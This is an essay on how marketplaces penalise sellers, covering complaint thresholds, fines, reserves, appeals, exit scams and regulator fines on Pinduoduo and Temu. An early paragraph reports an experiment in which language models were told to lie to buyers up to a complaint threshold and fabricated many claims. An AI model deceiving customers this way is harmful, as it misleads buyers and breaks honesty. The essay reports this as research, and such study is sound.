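In the last row, true complaints are only 1.5 times as common as false ones, and the rule has no effect on anyone. Yang and colleagues also found in their simulations that the rule stopped working when complaints became too unreliable. Before that point, the damage grew gradually. The most skillful liar misled 2.3% of buyers in the standard case, 8.8% when only 30% of misled buyers complained, and 12.5% when the false-complaint rate rose to 20%. They concluded that the remedy is a better complaint signal. Requiring buyers to return the item would help to provide one.

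That calculation uses a single complaint rate for all sellers. If buyers are slower to catch trusted sellers, as CARP assumes, trusted sellers can lie more often without being penalized. With the 92% and 20% used above, a seller with no reputation can mislead about 3% of his buyers before any penalty applies, and a five-star seller about 17%. The factor λ doesn't change these shares, because it multiplies only the complaints above the threshold.

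The threshold is hard to find. When the researchers told language models to lie as much as they could without crossing it, the models overshot, fabricated 47% to 77% of their added claims and lost their reputations. But a human fraudster with several accounts could learn the threshold by sacrificing a few of them.

The forgiven margin also protects large sellers better than small ones. An honest seller with 1,000 sales expects 50 false complaints and has much less than one chance in a thousand of exceeding 75. An honest seller with 20 sales expects one, but has about a 26% chance of getting at least two, which puts him at 10% or more, above the threshold. A marketplace should wait until it has seen enough sales before penalizing a seller, or allow small sellers a wider margin, though this also gives new fraudsters more room. A rival can also use up a large seller's margin by filing about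 25 false complaints.

### Fines and the merchant protests of 2024

Marketplaces commonly fine merchants for every complaint they uphold, starting with the first. In July 2024, several hundred merchants who supplied Temu, Pinduoduo's sister site for buyers outside China, protested at company offices in Guangzhou, China, over fines and withheld payments. Temu said that the dispute was about the quality and compliance of the merchants' goods and involved several million yuan, and that the merchants had declined to use the arbitration and legal channels in their contracts.

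Suppose that a marketplace charges five times the price for every complaint it accepts. The conditions for deterring cheats and keeping honest sellers then look like this:

| | $15 item | $7 item |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $75 | $35 |
| Honest seller's profit before fines | $10 | $2 |
| Gap between *d* and *q* needed to deter cheating | 6.7 points | 14.3 points |
| False-penalty rate that takes the whole profit | 13.3% | 5.7% |

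Such fines easily deter cheating, even if the marketplace catches only one cheat in five. They are much more likely to fail the participation condition, starting with the cheap goods that Temu and Pinduoduo are known for. If 5% of honest sales end in a false complaint, the seller of the $7 item pays an average of $1.75 per sale in fines out of his $2 profit. At 6%, he loses money on average. Honest merchants can therefore be right to protest against fines that deter cheating well. Whether they were right in Guangzhou depends on the rate of false complaints, which neither side's account establishes.

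Temu's business model made the fines harder to contest. Under its main arrangement at the time, merchants sent their stock to Temu's warehouses, and Temu set the retail price and dealt with the buyers. A merchant who has no contact with the buyer and no control over the last stage of delivery has little evidence to defend himself.

Exempting a set share of complaints from penalties would help these merchants a great deal. Suppose the marketplace charges $75 only for each complaint above 7.5% of sales. An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate pays nothing, provided he has enough sales that chance complaints don't push him over the threshold. A seller who ships nothing, and whose buyers complain 60% of the time, pays about $39 a sale, far more than the $5 he saves by not shipping. However, a seller can cheat about one buyer in 22 without paying a fine, which saves him an average of 23 cents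 per sale.

### Payment reserves

Amazon relies more on holding sellers' money than on fining them. Under its delivery-date reserve, it holds the proceeds of each order until seven days after delivery, which gives the buyer time to complain. The reserve works like escrow, except that Amazon treats a buyer who doesn't complain as having approved the order.

Unlike a fixed stake, a reserve grows with the number of orders. The seller in the previous section could collect 20 orders of $15 a day. If delivery takes five days, Amazon holds 12 days of his sales, or $3,600. A fraudster who lists goods he never had would get nothing before the first buyers complained. An honest seller who could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money loses about five cents a sale. He doesn't need savings to post a bond, but he must pay $1,200 in shipping costs before his first payment arrives.

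A reserve protects buyers only until the marketplace releases the money, so a buyer who discovers after a month that her handbag is counterfeit is too late. The release date also depends on the courier's record, which gives a dishonest seller a reason to post an empty envelope to an address in the buyer's town and present the scan as proof of delivery. Longer reserves catch more of these cases but tie up more of every honest seller's money.

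A marketplace that withholds a seller's balance as punishment, as the protesting merchants said Temu did, is using a reserve for a different purpose. The size of the penalty then depends on how much money the seller was owed, not on what he did. A seller suspended in his busiest week loses several times as much as one who committed the same offense in a quiet week.

### Suspensions and appeals

Suspension is a marketplace's most severe penalty. If suspended, the seller in the previous section who earns $200 a month would lose his $20,000 of future business. The threat costs the marketplace nothing while he behaves, and the potential loss is large enough to deter almost any fraud on a single order.

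Mistaken suspensions are correspondingly expensive. Suppose that each month there is a 1% chance that the marketplace permanently expels this seller by mistake. His business is then worth only about $10,000, because the risk of expulsion reduces the value of future income as much as interest of 1% a month does. If an appeal reverses nine in ten of these mistakes within a month, the business is worth about $18,000, so a reliable appeals process would be worth about $8,000 to him.

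Overturning wrong penalties strengthens deterrence, since a seller with more to lose takes more care. But cheats also appeal, so some correct penalties may be overturned. Suppose a marketplace punishes 60% of cheats and 20% of honest sellers, and appeals then overturn a fifth of the correct penalties and three quarters of the wrong ones. After appeals, 48% of cheats and 5% of honest sellers are still punished.

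| | Without appeals | With appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats punished | 60% | 48% |
| Honest sellers punished | 20% | 5% |
| Smallest penalty that deters cheating | $12.50 | $11.63 |
| Cost to an honest seller per sale | $2.50 | $0.58 |

Appeals are worth having here even though they let some cheats off. They would do harm if cheats could win them nearly as easily as honest sellers, which would happen if the marketplace accepted any plausible letter. Suspended Amazon sellers usually have to submit a plan explaining what went wrong and how they will prevent it from happening again. This works for a seller who made a real error, but a seller who did nothing wrong has to explain a failure that never happened.

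Appeals are nearly useless to sellers who aren't told why they were suspended. In 2019, after an investigation by Germany's competition authority, Amazon agreed to give sellers 30 days' notice before closing an account in ordinary cases, and to explain suspensions. European Union rules have required online marketplaces to give reasons and handle complaints since July 2020. The EU's later Digital Services Act, much like the Chinese measures on refunds, also bars platforms from using software alone to decide appeals against their restrictions.

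### When fraud and fines pay the marketplace

All of these penalties depend on the marketplace wanting to stop fraud. It has a reason to, because cheated buyers leave, but the reason may be weak. Suppose it charges a 10% commission, or $1.50 on the $15 item, and a buyer makes one such purchase a month. At an interest rate of 1% a month, the commissions on her future purchases are worth $150 today.

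If 20% of cheated buyers leave for good, each fraud costs the marketplace $30 in lost commissions and earns it $1.50, so it would spend up to $28.50 to prevent one. If only 2% leave, because the other sites are worse or have fewer sellers, the loss falls to $3, and the marketplace would spend no more than $1.50 to prevent a fraud that costs the buyer $15. A dominant marketplace can therefore tolerate frauds that a smaller rival would have to stop.

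How a marketplace charges sellers also affects their incentive to cheat. Roger and Vasconcelos (2013), in *Platform Pricing Structure and Moral Hazard*, model a marketplace whose own reputation suffers when its sellers cheat. They find that it can't eliminate this loss if it charges only for transactions, and that registration fees help. One possible reason is that a commission reduces the profit on every future honest sale, so a seller has less to lose by being expelled. A 10% commission cuts the profit on the $15 sale from $10 to $8.50, and the profit on a $7 item from $2 to $1.30. A registration fee doesn't reduce later profits, and a cheat has to pay it again for each new account.

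Fines create the opposite danger, that the marketplace will punish too much. If it keeps a $75 fine whenever a buyer complains, and 5% of honest sales draw false complaints, it earns an average of $3.75 in fines on each honest sale, two and a half times its commission. Investigating complaints properly would cost money and reduce this income. Only the risk that merchants will leave restrains the marketplace, and merchants with nowhere else to sell are slow to leave.

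The marketplace could pay fines into a fund that compensates other victims, or lower all sellers' fees by the same total, instead of keeping the money. Neither option gives it a reason to fine an innocent seller, provided that outsiders can check the accounts.

Such checks matter because the models assume that the marketplace announces its rules and keeps to them. In CARP, for example, the marketplace commits to the penalty before merchants write their listings. Real marketplaces write their own rules and can usually change them, so a seller can't weigh a penalty that may change after he has posted his bond. Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Beijing's market regulator summoned five large Chinese marketplaces over their sales promotions and rules. The regulator found that Pinduoduo had breached its legal duties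 with rules that freed it from liability in disputes over products. The terms of another marketplace, Xiaohongshu, allowed it to change the rules of a promotion unilaterally and treated continued participation as consent.

### Running off with the escrow

A marketplace that holds buyers' payments can keep them. This has happened repeatedly on darknet markets, which sell mainly illegal goods through software that hides their users' identities. The operators of Evolution disappeared in March 2015 with about $12 million of their customers' bitcoin. In April 2019, the operators of Wall Street Market took roughly $11 million, shortly before German police arrested them. Users call this kind of theft an exit scam. The victims can't easily go to the police, because most of the trade on these markets is illegal.

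The operator faces the same choice as a seller deciding whether to leave, except that the operator could steal the escrow balance. Suppose a market handles $10 million of sales a month, holds each payment for half a month and charges 5%. It has $5 million in escrow and earns $500,000 a month. At 1% interest a month, its future commissions are worth $50 million, so the operator would lose far more than it gained by stealing the escrow.

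If there is also a 10% chance each month that the police will close the market, the future commissions are worth only about $4.5 million. That is less than the escrow, so a selfish operator takes the escrow and leaves at once. At a 5% risk, the commissions are worth about $8.3 million, and he stays in an ordinary month. But if sales double before a holiday, the escrow rises to $10 million and he leaves. Police pressure can therefore bring on the theft, and buyers are most at risk when the market is busiest.

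Operators can make themselves easier to trust by holding less of their users' money. Releasing payments after one week instead of two halves the amount an operator could steal. A shared account that requires any two of three keys, like the one Bisq first used, stops the operator from taking the money alone, though the operator can still collude with a trader. A market that charges higher fees has more to lose by closing, so the higher fee acts as the kind of premium Klein and Leffler described.

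Courts can find the owners of lawful marketplaces, and the law often requires these marketplaces to keep customers' money separate from their own. These legal safeguards protect money in escrow far better than the prospect of future commissions does. They do much less to prevent subtler abuses, such as taking commissions from doubtful sellers or deciding every dispute in favor of whichever side is more likely to leave.

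### Fines on the marketplaces

Regulators have begun to penalize marketplaces much as marketplaces penalize sellers. The largest recent case in China concerned "ghost" food sellers, shops that take orders online without the premises or licenses they claim to have. In April 2026, the national market regulator imposed penalties totalling 3.6 billion yuan on seven marketplaces and barred them from adding new cake shops for three to nine months. Ding (2026), in *因190条违法广告，拼多多又“栽跟头”*, reports that Pinduoduo received the largest penalty, 1.52 billion yuan (over $210 million). The regulator also fined the company's legal representative 6.9 million yuan.

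Almost all of Pinduoduo's penalty came from a charge of 160,000 yuan, more than $22,000, for each shop whose documents it had failed to check, which implies about 9,500 shops. The total was only about five days of profit, based on the 27.2 billion yuan Pinduoduo earned in the second quarter of 2026. But deterrence depends on how the fine compares with the cost of obeying the law. If checking a shop's documents costs $50, a $22,000 fine makes checking worthwhile as long as the regulator catches more than about one in 440 unchecked shops.

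Other fines were much weaker. In September 2026, the Shanghai authorities fined Pinduoduo 540,000 yuan over 190 illegal advertisements, or about $400 each. One of the advertisements promised five centimeters of growth in a month. Chinese law normally sets the fine for false advertising at three to five times the advertising fee. Pinduoduo had kept no separate accounts of these fees, so the authorities had to use the law's alternative range of 200,000 to 1 million yuan. A marketplace that earns a lot from false advertisements may therefore pay less if it keeps poor records. Merchants paid even less. Ding mentions one shop on Pinduoduo that was fined 500 yuan, about $70, for calling a bean snack low in calories.

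In May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu €200 million under the Digital Services Act. The Commission said Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal goods on its site, including dangerous chargers and baby toys. It said Temu had relied on general information about the industry without testing what its own site sold, and had underestimated how often buyers would come across unsafe products. Temu called the fine excessive and said the decision reflected its 2024 systems, which it had since improved. By October, the German news report *Nach 200 Millionen Euro Strafe* (2026) was describing Temu's plans to protect consumers better.

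Like the marketplace, a regulator can't inspect millions of listings, so it judges whether the marketplace looks for bad ones. It therefore depends on information that the marketplace controls. According to Ding, the Chinese regulator found that Pinduoduo had repeatedly withheld information or supplied false information, and had obstructed officials, sometimes with violence. Yet the failure to check shops accounted for all but about 8 million yuan of the company's penalty, so obstruction can have added very little.

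The European penalties leave a similar opening. Temu faces further fines of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if its plan for correcting its failings falls short. In July 2026, the EU also accused it of failing to cooperate with a surprise inspection, an offense with a maximum fine of 1%. At those maximums, obstructing an inspection saves money on average if it lowers the chance of the larger fine by more than about 17 percentage points. The deterrence condition would support making the penalty for hiding evidence at least as large as the penalty for the violation the evidence might reveal.

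Heavy fines on marketplaces can also hurt honest sellers. Suppose a small shop brings a marketplace $500 a year in commissions, and there is a 3% chance that its documents are clever forgeries. If the regulator charged $22,000 for every fraudulent shop it found, however careful the marketplace had been, the marketplace would pay an average of up to $660 in fines for each shop like this. It would turn them all away, including the 97% that are genuine. The Chinese charge avoids most of this problem because it applies to shops that the marketplace never checked. A marketplace can avoid the fine by doing the checks, as long as the regulator makes clear which checks are enough. Shavell's model has a similar rule, under which people who took proper care owe nothing.
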